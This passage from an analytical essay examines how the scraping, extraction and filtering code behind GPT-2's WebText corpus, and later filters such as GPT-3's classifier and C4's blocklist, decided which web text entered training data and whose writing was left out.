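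Another file, train.py, can arrange dictionary entries for further training and put special markers between the word, its part of speech, the definition and the example. GPT-2 learns to produce the markers along with the text. When the website generates a word, post-prediction code uses the same markers to separate the definition from the example. Changing the markers in only one of the two kinds of code would break the website.

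The scraper's list of fields includes votes, which record what other users thought of a text, as karma does in WebText's 3-karma rule. A reader can't tell from the list whether a later step used the votes to drop unpopular definitions, and would have to follow them through the rest of the code to find out.

The scraper may not have supplied the website's training text. Hua and Raley write that the process of training the model starts with the scraper, but Ecosyste.ms' *This Word Does Not Exist*, which reproduces the project's instructions, lists Apple's built-in dictionaries as another source and links to a sample training run on a parsed dictionary. According to Digital Trends' *This A.I. makes up gibberish words and definitions that sound astonishingly real*, Dimson "stumbled upon the Mac dictionary as a potential training set". The public website probably used a model trained on Apple's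 dictionary. The code shows which corpora Dimson could have made, but establishing which one he used takes other evidence.

Hua and Raley also seem to have misread another file in the project, a "blacklist" of 5,763,399 words and phrases. They took it for a hate-speech filter and wondered why it contained harmless entries such as "and guards" and "more complex". It was more likely a list of existing words and phrases that the program used to reject anything that wasn't new. Digital Trends reports that the program's last step is to look up each generated word in the original training set to check that it isn't real. The list also contains strings such as "@-@", which is how WikiText, a test made from Wikipedia articles, writes a hyphen.

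A line of code that Hua and Raley quote in a footnote also suggests that the blacklist contains existing words rather than hate speech. It computes a score for "creative words" as 1 minus the share of generated words on the blacklist, so if 30 of 100 words are on the list, the score is 0.7. Excluding existing words makes sense as a way to measure creativity, but excluding hate speech hardly does. Misreading the blacklist doesn't affect their argument about pre-prediction code, but it shows how a cultural reading can fail when the critic is wrong about what the code does.

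### Objections

The sociologist Adrian Mackenzie, whom Hua and Raley quote as their main challenge, argued in 2017 that "code alone cannot fully diagram how machine learners make programs". He meant that what a machine learning system does comes from combining code with data, so nobody can find it in the program text. He didn't reject reading code, and Raley and Rhee (2023), in *Critical AI*, describe his book *Machine Learners* as a study of programming languages and algorithms alongside platforms and datasets.

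He is clearly right about model.py. The file produces gibberish with random weights and a plausible news story with OpenAI's weights. Hua and Raley reply that code still embodies design choices, and that much of the code around a model can be read in the ordinary way. A scraper is a good example, because a reader can understand a rule such as "at least 3 karma" before anyone applies it.

Even so, Mackenzie's objection applies to part of the WebText scraper. The text extractor Dragnet is a trained classifier, so its code alone doesn't explain its decisions either. Readable rules can also have effects that are hard to foresee. Running Newspaper, the other extractor, on a real forum page showed that it could reduce a discussion to a single post. To predict this from the scoring rule, a critic would also have needed to know how the forum arranged its HTML.

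Another objection is that scholars don't need a new category for the code that collects training data, because they already study the data, and a good study of a dataset covers how people made it. Raley and Rhee, for example, discuss the artist Anna Ridler, who took thousands of photographs of tulips, labelled them by hand, exhibited them as a work in its own right, and then used them to train an image generator. They call the dataset the "necessary precondition" of the later work. They contrast Ridler's methods with those behind ImageNet, a large image database whose makers relied on anonymous online workers for labels, and whose assumptions other critics have documented.

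The code helps explain why text is missing from a corpus. Suppose a corpus contains few conversations. Reddit's users may seldom have linked to forums, the extractor may have kept only one post from each thread, or a minimum length may have removed the short threads. All three would leave a similar gap, and the code helps to tell them apart. Measuring how often each one happened requires the data and ideally the discarded pages as well. So the objection is partly right, because when the corpus and a full account of its making are public, the term "pre-prediction code" is mainly a reminder to read the programs too.

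A more practical problem is that OpenAI never published the scraper. Hua and Raley attribute "politics and significance" to a program they could not read. Critics have to read substitutes, such as the code for OpenWebText2 or the Urban Dictionary scraper, and these can be misleading. OpenWebText, for example, does not perfectly match WebText.

Critics can study closed systems. Lai-Tze Fan, in an article in Marino and Douglass's special issue, used reverse engineering to examine the gendered design of Amazon's voice assistant Alexa without access to all its code. Amoore, Campolo and colleagues propose reading computer science papers as texts, partly because companies keep models secret. For WebText, this means reading OpenAI's brief descriptions closely and treating the reconstructions as experiments that show what such a pipeline can do. Claims about a particular line of OpenAI's scraper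 code are still guesses.

The idea of pre-prediction code seems to have attracted little direct discussion since 2023. Raley and Rhee cite the article, then still forthcoming, for its approach to method, without mentioning scrapers. *The Epistemology of Code in the Age of Machine Learning*, a later editorial in the same journal, traces the concept of code to around 1930, when people began to think of knowledge as the transformation of one representation into another. A scraper, which turns HTML into plain text by stated rules, fits that description better than a set of learned weights does. The most relevant work of 2025 and 2026 comes from machine learning researchers, who have compared text extractors by training models on their output.

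## What the pipeline kept and what it left out

The WebText scraper could influence GPT-2 only through the text it collected, so its influence depends on how that text differed from the rest of the web. Part of the difference is a selection effect, a systematic difference between a corpus and its source caused by the rule for including pages.

### How selection changes the mix

Suppose p(x) is the share of the web's pages that are of kind x, and π(x) is the chance that such a page passes every step of the pipeline. Pages of kind x then make up this share of the corpus:

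q(x) = p(x)π(x) / Σ p(y)π(y)

The sum over every kind of page, y, equals the fraction of the whole web that gets through, and dividing by it makes the shares add up to 1. Pretraining lowers the average loss on the corpus, so it fits the model to q(x), with no access to p(x).

The numbers in this example are invented:

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the web | 10% | 90% |
| Chance of passing step 1 | 30% | 2% |
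| Chance of then passing step 2 | 90% | 60% |
| Chance of passing both | 27% | 1.2% |
| Surviving pages, as a share of the web | 2.7% | 1.08% |
| Share of the corpus | 71% | 29% |

Type A makes up a tenth of the web but almost three-quarters of the corpus. It starts at odds of 1 page to every 9 of type B. Step 1 multiplies those odds by 30/2, or 15, and step 2 by 90/60, or 1.5, which gives 2.5 to 1. The change in the mix depends only on these ratios, not on how strict the steps are. If the pipeline had kept one page in a thousand of each type, the corpus would have been tiny but still 10 per cent type A.

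Page length also matters because training data is measured in tokens rather than pages. If type A pages were twice as long as type B pages, type A would supply five-sixths of the tokens.

Chance also makes a corpus differ from its source. If a program drew 1,000 pages at random from this invented web, the share of type A pages would typically differ from the true 10 per cent by about 1 percentage point. With 8 million pages, it would typically differ by about 0.01 points. A larger corpus reduces this random error but not a selection effect. Ten times as many pages gathered through the same two steps would still be 71 per cent type A.

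Prejudice in a corpus can come from the source as well as from selection. If many web pages insult a group of people, a pipeline that gave every page the same chance of being kept would pass on the insults in their original proportion. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), an active minority of users produces most of the web's content, and people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies are over-represented among them. Selection can make such a skew larger or smaller. To tell which, a researcher has to measure both the source and the corpus, but many audits measure only the corpus.

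### Which sites supplied the text

Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, counted the websites in OpenWebText, the public reconstruction of GPT-2's corpus. Its documents come from about 311,000 domains (site addresses such as bbc.co.uk), and 1 per cent of those domains supply 75 per cent of the documents. That averages roughly 1,900 documents each for some 3,100 large sites, and six or seven each for the others.

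The ten largest sources are all news organisations or, in the case of go.com, the home of ABC News and the sports network ESPN. OpenAI's own list of the most frequent domains in WebText looks quite different:

| Rank | OpenWebText, with documents | OpenAI's list for WebText |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | bbc.co.uk (116,000) | Google |
| 2 | theguardian.com (115,000) | Archive |
| 3 | washingtonpost.com (89,000) | Blogspot |
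| 4 | nytimes.com (88,000) | GitHub |
| 5 | reuters.com (79,000) | The New York Times |
| 6 | huffingtonpost.com (72,000) | WordPress |
| 7 | cnn.com (70,000) | The Washington Post |
| 8 | cbc.ca (67,000) | Wikia |
| 9 | dailymail.co.uk (58,000) | BBC |
| 10 | go.com (48,000) | The Guardian |

The two lists probably count different things. OpenAI's list gives about 1.5 million entries for Google, which would be almost a fifth of WebText's 8 million documents. That is hard to believe, because many Google links lead to maps, searches or apps with little text to extract. The figure is more plausible as the number of Google links among the 45 million that OpenAI collected before extraction and cleaning, whereas the OpenWebText figures count the documents left after those steps. OpenAI also grouped addresses under bare names, so "Google" can cover many separate services and "Blogspot" thousands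 of separate blogs. The difference between the lists is therefore poor evidence that GPT-2 was trained on less news than OpenWebText contains.

News is prominent on either count, but it may be less dominant than Gururangan and colleagues suggest when they call mainstream news "the overwhelming majority of content". Their ten largest domains make up only about a tenth of the documents, and they also found many blogs, sports sites and technology sites among the common sources.

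The web as a whole has a different mix of subjects. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, sorted the million most visited websites by subject. Shopping sites were the largest group, at 18.6 per cent, and a sample of Common Crawl had broadly the same mix. This is only a rough baseline for WebText, since it counts sites instead of pages and dates from eight years after WebText's last Reddit link, but no shop appears among OpenWebText's ten largest sources. Following links from page to page seems to have reproduced the web's mix fairly well, while Reddit's users shifted it towards news.

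### Who voted and who wrote

In 2016, near the end of the period in which users posted WebText's links, just 4 per cent of American adults used Reddit, according to the polling organisation Pew Research Center (2016). Pew Research Center's *Seven-in-Ten Reddit Users Get News on the Site* describes those who got news there:

| | Reddit news users | All US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 71% | 49% |
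| Aged 18 to 29 | 59% | 22% |
| Liberal | 47% | 24% |

Of the news users, 39 per cent called themselves moderate and 13 per cent conservative. Gururangan and colleagues apply Pew's sex and age figures for these users to Reddit users in general, though Pew found that Reddit users as a whole leaned the same way.

These figures are only a guide to who chose WebText's pages. Pew surveyed American adults, while Reddit also has teenage and foreign users. Pew asked who used the site, and people who vote on posts may differ from people who only read them.

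The voters also didn't write most of the pages. A 20-year-old student who upvotes a *Washington Post* article adds a professional journalist's prose, edited to the newspaper's house style, to the corpus. Journalists are also unrepresentative, but in other ways. Gururangan and colleagues cite 2018 figures showing that racial minorities made up 37 per cent of the US population but 17 per cent of newsroom staff and 13 per cent of newsroom leaders.

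The tastes of the Reddit users who voted on links probably affected which subjects and opinions got into GPT-2's training text, but the language came mainly from the people who wrote the linked pages. The predominance of young men among the voters is therefore no reason to expect GPT-2 to write like a young man. Gehman and colleagues don't distinguish voters from writers when they say that relying on Reddit's popularity scores skews whose "language and perspectives" reach the model, and give as their example that Reddit's users are mostly male.

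The scraped text doesn't directly reflect even the voters' interests. Over three months in 2015, the main news forum ranked ninth on Reddit by number of comments, and the world news forum tenth. Forums about video games, sport and general amusement were busier. Pew also found that 62 per cent of posts that drew comments about presidential candidates linked to another website, and a quarter of those links went to common image and video hosts. A text extractor gets little from a picture but can get several hundred words from a news article, so the extraction step probably also favoured news, regardless of what Reddit's users liked best.

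### Is 3 karma too low to matter?

A post needed a net gain of only two votes, so the threshold may not have filtered out much. WebText might be a large sample of whatever people link to.

Somebody also had to post a page on Reddit before the karma threshold could apply to it. Few people have ever posted a plumber's price list or a parish newsletter there, while a major newspaper's articles appear every day. In the formula, π(x) includes the chance that somebody posts the page, which can differ between kinds of page by a factor of hundreds or thousands. Dropping the karma threshold would have let in more of the pages that Reddit's users posted, but none that they never posted.

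A low threshold can also favour pages that many people post, since one successful post was apparently enough for inclusion. Suppose, for illustration, that each post independently has a one-in-three chance of reaching 3 karma. A page that five people post then has an 87 per cent chance of inclusion (1 − (2/3)⁵), compared with 33 per cent for a page that one person posts.

Some independent evidence suggests that Reddit-linked text is distinctive. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) trained a classifier to tell OpenWebText from random Common Crawl text and applied it to pages from 10.3 million websites. Pages from news and media sites were about three times as likely as the average page to score in the top tenth. This result reflects every step in making OpenWebText, from the posting of links to the cleaning of text, so it can't isolate the effect of the votes. Comparing pages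 just below and just above 3 karma in the raw downloads behind OpenWebText2 would test that effect more directly.

### Toxic and unreliable pages

Gehman and colleagues checked how much offensive text WebText contained despite OpenAI's blocklist of subreddits. They used Perspective API, an automatic scorer that Google offers to websites for moderating comments. Google defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion.

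The scorer is a neural network trained on comments from Wikipedia, *The New York Times* and other news sites. It gives each text a score between 0 and 1, which its makers calibrated to be read as a probability. Gehman and colleagues called a document toxic if it scored 0.5 or above. When three of them judged 100 OpenWebText documents by hand, they agreed with the scorer 88 per cent of the time.

By this measure 4.3 per cent of WebText was toxic, against 2.1 per cent of OpenWebText, which has no known blocklist. In a corpus of 8 million documents, 4.3 per cent is about 340,000. Perspective API also scores other qualities, and they don't all point the same way:

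| Documents scoring 0.5 or more | WebText | OpenWebText |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 4.3% | 2.1% |
| Severe toxicity | 4.1% | 1.4% |
| Sexual content | 4.4% | 3.1% |
| Profanity | 4.1% | 2.5% |
| Insult | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| Attack on an identity | 5.0% | 5.5% |
| Threat | 4.2% | 5.5% |
| Flirtation | 4.3% | 7.9% |

The two corpora differ in many ways, so WebText's higher scores don't show that the blocklist backfired. A version of WebText made without the list might have scored higher still, but nobody outside OpenAI has seen one. Dragnet, which only OpenAI used, may also have raised the scores by keeping readers' comments. WebText's eight percentages are also oddly close together, all between 4.1 and 5.0, possibly because one group of unusual documents scores high on everything. If so, part of the gap could come from text that confuses the scorer.

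The figures also don't show whether Reddit's users chose more offensive pages than a random sample would contain. Gehman and colleagues compare the figures with an estimate that 0.1 to 3 per cent of online content is abusive, and conclude that the corpora reflect natural rates. But that estimate comes from a study of Twitter, and a long document has more room for an insult than a tweet.

#### Errors in the scorer

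Perspective API relies heavily on particular words. Earlier researchers had found that it overrates the toxicity of sentences that merely mention a minority, such as "I'm a gay man", and of text in African American English. Gehman and colleagues checked for the second problem in sentences from OpenWebText that they had split in half. The toxicity score rose with the likelihood that a text was in African American English, with a correlation of 0.16 for the first halves and 0.21 for the second. The direction agrees with the earlier findings, but both correlations are weak (0.21 accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation), and correlation alone can't separate the scorer's mistakes from real differences between the texts.

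Toxicity classifiers also tend to do worse on text unlike their training material. *Toxicity of the Commons* (Arnett, Jones and colleagues, 2024) tested a classifier made for modern web text on historical books and newspapers. The classifier gave higher scores to passages with many capital letters and to harmless uses of words such as "fear" and "army". WebText's articles are much closer than old newspapers to the comments Perspective API learned from, but they still differ from comments. The 4.3 per cent therefore includes some harmless documents and leaves out prejudice expressed politely.

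#### Where the pages had circulated

Gehman and colleagues also had evidence that doesn't depend on the scorer. OpenWebText includes web addresses, so they could look up where on Reddit each page had appeared. They then focused on the roughly 2.3 million documents that WebText and OpenWebText share.

At least 63,000 of these shared documents had appeared in subreddits that Reddit later banned or quarantined. (A quarantine hides a forum from anyone who hasn't asked to see it.) They include at least 40,000 from r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, and 4,000 from the white nationalist r/WhiteRights. The true numbers are higher because the lists of forums and the matching of documents were incomplete.

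The 63,000 documents linked from these forums are 2.7 per cent of those that appear in both WebText and OpenWebText. OpenWebText as a whole has 212,000 such documents, also about 2.7 per cent. If OpenAI's blocklist had covered these forums effectively, the share should be smaller among the documents that made it into WebText. Evidently the blocklist didn't cover them effectively, or the same pages got in through other forums. OpenAI could hardly have relied on Reddit's own judgement of r/The_Donald, because Reddit quarantined it only in June 2019, after GPT-2 had appeared.

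Documents linked from hateful forums scored as toxic more often than others. Gehman and colleagues print one from r/WhiteRights that accuses an "anti White media" of lying about terrorism. People on these forums also share ordinary news reports, so a link there doesn't by itself make a page hateful.

They also compared news sites with published ratings of factual reliability. At least 272,000 of the shared documents came from sites rated low or mixed. The paper gives this as 12 per cent of the shared documents that have a rating, but it is also 12 per cent of all 2.3 million shared documents, so the proportion among rated documents may be larger. The ratings apply to whole sites, and a site of mixed reliability publishes many accurate stories, so the figure doesn't count false articles, but it does show that requiring a few upvotes did not keep out unreliable sites.

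### English pages and varieties of English

By Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's count, about half of the million most visited websites are mainly in English. A filter that keeps only English is therefore meant to remove a large part of the web, but it can also remove English text by mistake.

Lucy and colleagues measured such mistakes using "about" pages, where website owners describe themselves. They worked out where each site came from and ran four language detectors on its pages, including FastText, which OpenWebText's makers used. They then removed the pages that scored lowest as English. Filtering with CLD2, another of the detectors, removed pages associated with Eastern Asia 2.4 times as often as pages associated with Northern Europe. All four detectors gave Asian pages lower scores than pages from other continents, even after the team accounted for subject and length.

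The team found two causes. Detectors misidentify English full of product names, personal names and foreign places, and some pages really are in two languages, with a Chinese paragraph beside its English translation. Pipelines usually accept or reject whole pages, so rejecting a page for its Chinese also discards its English. The study started from pages that FastText had already scored as more likely English than not, so it leaves out the worst mistakes.

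#### African American Language

Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, searched 12 corpora for African American Language, a rule-governed variety of English that many Black Americans use. Its features include the habitual "be" in "He be driving". A classifier labelled 2,684 of OpenWebText's 8 million documents, or 0.03 per cent, as African American Language. The shares in the other corpora ranged from 0.0009 per cent in FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational pages, to 0.18 per cent in the lightly filtered RedPajama-v2.

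The classifier made many errors, and it was wrong more often when it assigned a higher probability. Three native speakers of African American Language read samples of the texts it had picked out of C4, Google's cleaned version of Common Crawl. They found features of the variety in 45 per cent of the texts it scored between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23 per cent of those it scored at 0.9 or above. Many of the errors were lists of search terms or the names of rappers. If the classifier did equally badly on OpenWebText, fewer than half of the 2,684 documents it picked out there contain African American Language, although it will also have missed pages that use the variety only in places.

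It is harder to say what the right share would be. Deas and colleagues compare the corpora with the population of the United States, and by that standard African American Language is extremely scarce. But it is largely a spoken variety, and many of its speakers use standard English when they write for a website, so some of the scarcity must exist in the source text before any pipeline selects from it.

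C4 can be used to separate the two because it exists both with and without one of its filters, a blocklist that removes any page containing a word from a list of obscenities. C4 has 395 million documents without the blocklist and 365 million with it, so the blocklist removed about 8 per cent of all pages. It removed 37 per cent of the documents that the classifier labelled as African American Language, reducing them from 447,032 to 280,604. Both versions come from the same source and differ only in this rule, so this is a selection effect in the strict sense. In the formula, π was 0.92 for pages in general and 0.63 for those labelled as African American Language.

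The reason may be hip hop lyrics rather than dialect as such, since lyrics make up part of what the classifier finds and contain many of the listed words. The filter also changed the mix of grammatical features in the pages that stayed. Dropping the verb "to be", as in "he running", was the most common feature without the blocklist and much less common with it. A model trained on the filtered version would therefore get less text in the dialect, and that text would misrepresent its grammar.

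### Places and publishers missing from newer corpora

Newer corpora are far larger than WebText but still cover regions and languages unevenly. In *FineWeb-CLaR*, Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) tried to assign a country to each of the 30.9 billion documents in FineWeb and FineWeb-2, its companion for other languages. Some regions had more than a hundred times as much text as others. They counted 1.33 billion documents in English from the United Kingdom and 546 in Chichewa, a major language of Malawi.

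The team inferred location from web addresses alone, which worked for only a quarter of the documents. A .uk ending suggests a country but .com gives little indication of one, which probably helps explain why Britain, not the United States, comes out as the largest source of English. Even among the labels the team trusted most, only 41 per cent matched the country declared on the page. The evidence is also thin because a single website supplied more than half of the documents in about a third of the language and country combinations they studied closely.

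In an earlier version of the same audit, the Caribbean seemed to be missing from FineWeb for every cultural topic the team looked for. This gap came from the team's sampling, not from how FineWeb was made. The sample contained only about a fiftieth of the English text, and Caribbean pages are often in English. The gap disappeared when the team used the full data.

Material from other regions does appear to be scarce. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) cites a large audit of text, speech and video datasets in which South American material averaged less than 0.2 per cent, with no sign of improvement in recent years.

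Website owners have meanwhile added a step that didn't exist when OpenAI built WebText. Since August 2023 they have been able to turn away OpenAI's training crawler, GPTBot, through robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers which pages they may fetch. Compliance is voluntary, but the main AI companies' crawlers have generally respected it. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared the files of 3,668 news outlets with ratings of their accuracy and politics:

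| News outlets | Share blocking GPTBot |
|---|---|
| High factual reporting | 55.4% |
| Mixed factual reporting | 8.4% |
| Low factual reporting | 3.7% |
| Politically neutral | 58.0% |
| Left-leaning | 19.6% |
| Right-leaning | 4.1% |

A crawler that obeys these files can still collect text from 96.3 per cent of the least accurate outlets, but from only 44.6 per cent of the most accurate. If the two groups started out with equal amounts of text, the crawler would end up with about twice as much from the least accurate group.

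The effect on actual corpora is less clear. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the share of FineWeb's text from highly factual news sources fell from 0.46 per cent in its 2020 release to 0.26 per cent in 2025. But FineWeb depends on Common Crawl's crawler, not GPTBot, and the mix of pages could have changed for other reasons. The share of text that scored as educational rose slightly over a similar period. Some publishers that block most AI crawlers, including *The Wall Street Journal* and *Le Monde*, allow OpenAI's under licensing agreements, so a newspaper disappearing from public corpora may still be in a commercial one.

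## How filters decide which text counts as good

Many of the rules that change a corpus's mix are quality filters, which keep or discard documents according to the developers' idea of good text. Developers often leave that idea vague. Gururangan and colleagues cite two teams, one of them OpenAI's, that referred to "high-quality" text and gave Wikipedia as an example without explaining exactly what they meant.

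### Four meanings of quality

Researchers who work on training data use the word in at least four ways:

| Good text is text that... | How developers test for it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| is legible | fixed rules about lines, words and symbols | the rules behind C4 |
| people liked | votes or links | WebText's 3-karma rule |
| resembles a reference set | a classifier trained on chosen examples | GPT-3's filter |
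| raises benchmark scores | training models on different selections and comparing them | DataComp-LM |

Rules for legibility depend only on the form of a page's text. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) describes the rules used to build the C4 corpus. Google's researchers deleted every line that had fewer than three words or didn't end in a punctuation mark such as a full stop, and then deleted every page with fewer than five sentences. This removes menus and buttons, but also the list of ingredients from a recipe.

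*The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) proposes a milder rule that discards a page if fewer than 12 per cent of its lines end in punctuation. The FineWeb team found this threshold by comparing two versions of the same crawl, one it treated as high quality and one it treated as low quality. Even a rule about punctuation can therefore depend on an earlier judgement about which text is better.

The four meanings of "good" can conflict. A privacy policy is legible, but few people would upvote it. Very popular song lyrics may still fail a rule about punctuation.

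### How WebText became the standard

WebText's pages counted as good because people on Reddit had voted for links to them. In 2020 OpenAI announced GPT-3, a much larger successor to GPT-2. It trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, but even an expanded version of WebText had only 19 billion. So the company went back to Common Crawl, which it had rejected for GPT-2, and used WebText to decide which of the crawl's pages to keep.

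A classifier compared the words on each page with those in WebText, Wikipedia and a collection of books, and pages that resembled this reference text were more likely to be included. The filter therefore favored pages similar to text that people had liked, without any votes on the pages themselves. An article that no Reddit user had ever posted could now qualify if it read like the articles they did post, and a page that people loved could be rejected because its style was unusual.

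OpenAI also adjusted the strictness of the filter to match the scores that WebText received. It trained GPT-3 directly on the expanded WebText, which made up about 4 per cent of the available tokens but 22 per cent of the training mix. Training went through that text almost three times but covered less than half of the filtered Common Crawl pages.

### The GPT-3 filter step by step

The classifier used logistic regression, a standard method for sorting items into two groups. A program split each document into words and counted them. The classifier multiplied each count by a weight, added up the results and turned the sum into a score between 0 and 1:

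s = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ))

Here x₁ to xₙ are the word counts, w₁ to wₙ are the weights, and b is a constant. A sum of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a sum of 2 gives 0.88, and a sum of −2 gives 0.12. Training adjusted the weights so that reference documents scored high and random Common Crawl documents scored low. Word order didn't affect the score, so "The minister denied the report" and "The report denied the minister" would score the same. This kind of filter can't detect whether a statement is true.

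The negative examples were unfiltered Common Crawl pages, which include plenty of good writing. The score therefore measures how typical a page is of the reference text compared with the crawl. If a kind of page makes up a share r of the reference text and c of the crawl, the best possible classifier, trained on equal numbers of positive and negative examples, would give it a score of r / (r + c). If plumbers' price lists were 2 per cent of the crawl and 0.1 per cent of the reference text, they would score about 0.05, and film reviews with the opposite shares would score about 0.95, regardless of the quality of either.

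OpenAI didn't simply discard every page below a certain score. It drew a random number X for each document and kept the document only if

X > 1 − s

The number came from a Pareto distribution, in which small values are common and large ones rare, with the shape parameter α set to 9. OpenAI used a function from NumPy, a programming library, whose version of the distribution starts at zero. (The classical version starts at 1, so practically every page would have passed.) The density, according to the documentation of NumPy, is α / (x + 1)^(α + 1). Integrating it from 1 − s upwards gives the chance that a document survives:

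P(keep) = (2 − s)⁻⁹

A score of 0 still leaves a chance of about 1 in 500, and a score of 1 guarantees survival. The table applies the rule to an invented crawl of a million pages:

| Score | Chance of survival | Pages before | Expected pages after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3% | 900,000 | 2,789 |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 90,000 | 2,341 |
| 0.9 | 42% | 10,000 | 4,241 |

The high-scoring pages grow from 1 per cent of the crawl to 45 per cent of what remains. The low-scoring pages still make up 30 per cent because there were so many of them. OpenAI wanted to keep some documents unlike the reference text. Of the examples above, the film reviews would have about a 66 per cent chance of being kept and the price lists about 0.2 per cent, a ratio of roughly 270 to 1.

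Filtering cut the Common Crawl text from 45 terabytes to 570 gigabytes, or by 98.7 per cent, although removing duplicates accounts for a little of that. OpenAI reported that the filter improved the model's predictions on several other samples of text, but published no detailed comparison.

### Whose writing resembles the reference text

Gururangan and colleagues wanted to know whose writing such a filter would keep. OpenAI hadn't released its classifier, so they built a copy. Their positive examples were 80 million words each from OpenWebText, Wikipedia and Books3, a large collection of e-books. Their negative examples were 240 million words from Common Crawl. The copy also counted pairs of neighbouring words. It correctly sorted 91.7 per cent of the text they held back for testing.

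They ran it on American high school newspapers, because these are all the same kind of publication and each has a location that can be matched to census data. They began with 1.95 million articles from 2,483 schools that used the same website template. They then kept only high school articles from 2010 to 2019, in papers with at least 100 articles, which left 910,000 articles from 1,410 schools.

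The school articles scored lower than professional news, as expected from a filter trained partly on journalism. In 10,000 opinion pieces, articles about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than articles about food, and those about sport scored 25 points higher. Doubling an article's length raised its score by 9 points, and using "I", "we" or "you" lowered it by 5.

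The team then compared the average scores of 968 schools with facts about the schools and their surroundings. Other things being equal, the average rose by about 1 point for each of these differences:

- a 14-point fall in the percentage of the county's people who live in rural areas
- a 17-point rise in the percentage of local adults with a college degree
- a doubling of local home values
- a fourfold increase in the number of students

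Public schools scored 1.5 points higher than private ones.

These effects are small separately but can add up. The published regression predicts an average score of about 0.36 for a public school with 2,000 students in a fully urban county where 60 per cent of adults have degrees and the typical home costs $800,000. It predicts about 0.24 for a public school with 500 students in a county that is 80 per cent rural, where 20 per cent of adults have degrees and the typical home costs $100,000. Both predictions assume 16 students per teacher.

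GPT-3's keep rule would magnify that gap. An article that scores 0.36 has a 1.2 per cent chance of being kept, compared with 0.6 per cent for one that scores 0.24. Gururangan and colleagues didn't make this calculation, and individual articles vary widely around a school's average. But it suggests that a difference of a few points in the score can substantially affect what gets into a corpus.

Together, the school and neighbourhood factors explained only 14 per cent of the variation in average scores (R² = 0.14), so a school's location is a poor guide to its score. The factors are also hard to separate. When the team added the racial make-up of each school, home values no longer had a statistically significant effect. When it instead added the Republican share of the 2016 vote, that share was strongly and negatively associated with the scores, and neither home values nor the rural share remained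 significant. The general pattern is fairly well supported, but the study can't establish that wealth itself is the cause.

The regression on schools also did not control for the articles' subject or length. Students at large, well-funded schools may write longer articles and write about politics more often. If so, the filter would still remove more writing from poorer and more rural places, but more because of its subject and length than because of how students there use English.

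### Comparing the filter with human judgements

Gururangan and colleagues also compared the filter's scores with three human standards of good writing. One was factual reliability. They ran the filter on about 9,900 articles from news sites that fact-checkers rated as reliable and 7,700 from sites rated as unreliable, and found no statistically significant difference in scores. With so many articles, a large difference would very likely have shown up.

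The researchers next ran the filter on 12,100 essays from the Test of English as a Foreign Language. Its scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' grades and depended far more on the essay question. After adjusting for the grade, essays on whether advertisements make products seem better than they are scored 69 points higher than essays on whether it is best to travel in a group. Test-takers tend to answer the travel question with personal experiences, and the filter also gave low scores to personal writing in the school newspapers.

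The researchers also scored books that had won a Pulitzer Prize, a leading American award for journalism and literature. Non-fiction and novels scored well, but winning poetry and plays scored even lower than fan fiction. Some of the winning books came from Books3, which had also supplied positive examples for the classifier. This overlap should have raised their scores, if it had any effect.

These results show that "quality" can be a misleading word for a measure of resemblance. They don't prove that OpenAI's filter failed, because OpenAI never claimed that it could recognise truth or literary merit. The human standards are also biased, as Gururangan and colleagues acknowledge. White authors, for example, had won 84 per cent of Pulitzer Prizes by 2016.

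Gururangan and colleagues interpret their findings using the idea of a language ideology, a usually unspoken belief about which ways of using language are better or more correct. The ideology has to lie in the choice of reference text and in the decision to call similar text "high quality", because a list of word weights has no beliefs. They accept that every corpus needs some selection and argue that developers should choose text to suit a model's purpose and explain the choice. This is reasonable, but it leaves a hard problem for anyone building a general-purpose model, and they think a truly general-purpose corpus is impossible.

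### Word lists and occupations

The purpose of C4's blocklist was to keep out offensive text, so it fits none of the four meanings of "good" well. The list began as a way to stop a search engine from suggesting rude words.

Dodge and colleagues grouped 100,000 of the removed pages by vocabulary. Only 31 per cent were in largely sexual groups, and other groups covered science, medicine, law and politics. The list was especially likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientation. In samples of removed pages, 22 per cent of those that mentioned "lesbian" and 36 per cent of those that mentioned "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Most pages in these samples contained the kind of material the list was meant to catch, but the list also removed discussions of same-sex marriage.

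The removal rates also varied with the variety of English:

| Most likely variety of English | Pages removed by the blocklist |
|---|---|
| African American | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

These labels came from a model trained on tweets from places with known racial demographics, so they are rough guesses when applied to web pages. But the 42 per cent is close to the 37 per cent that Deas and colleagues later measured with a different classifier. Dodge and colleagues recommended that developers stop using blocklists on web text.

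Lucy and colleagues examined a wider range of filters in their study of websites with "about" pages. They took one other page from each site and scored it with copies of six quality filters and the four language detectors. They then worked out which pages would remain if only the top-scoring tenth were kept, and which would be lost if the bottom-scoring tenth were removed. If occupation made no difference, each figure in the table below would be about 10 per cent.

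| Reference text for the classifier | Website owners whose pages survived most often | Website owners whose pages went most often |
|---|---|---|
| OpenWebText | game developers (43%), game designers (39%) | home inspectors (31%), residential specialists (27%) |
| Wikipedia, OpenWebText and books | correspondents (38%), game developers (37%) | home inspectors (33%), realtors (24%) |
| Pages cited on Wikipedia | correspondents (32%), mayors (30%) | quilters (25%), home inspectors (24%) |
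| Wikipedia | laureates (35%), sopranos (33%) | wedding planners (21%), home inspectors (20%) |

The classifier trained on OpenWebText also gave high scores to data scientists and software engineers, which is consistent with technology sites being among that corpus's common sources. If the makers of a corpus use WebText or a copy of it as their reference, Reddit users' choices of links can therefore affect that corpus even if it contains none of those links. Home inspectors scored low on all four classifiers, probably because none of the reference sets contains much about home inspection.

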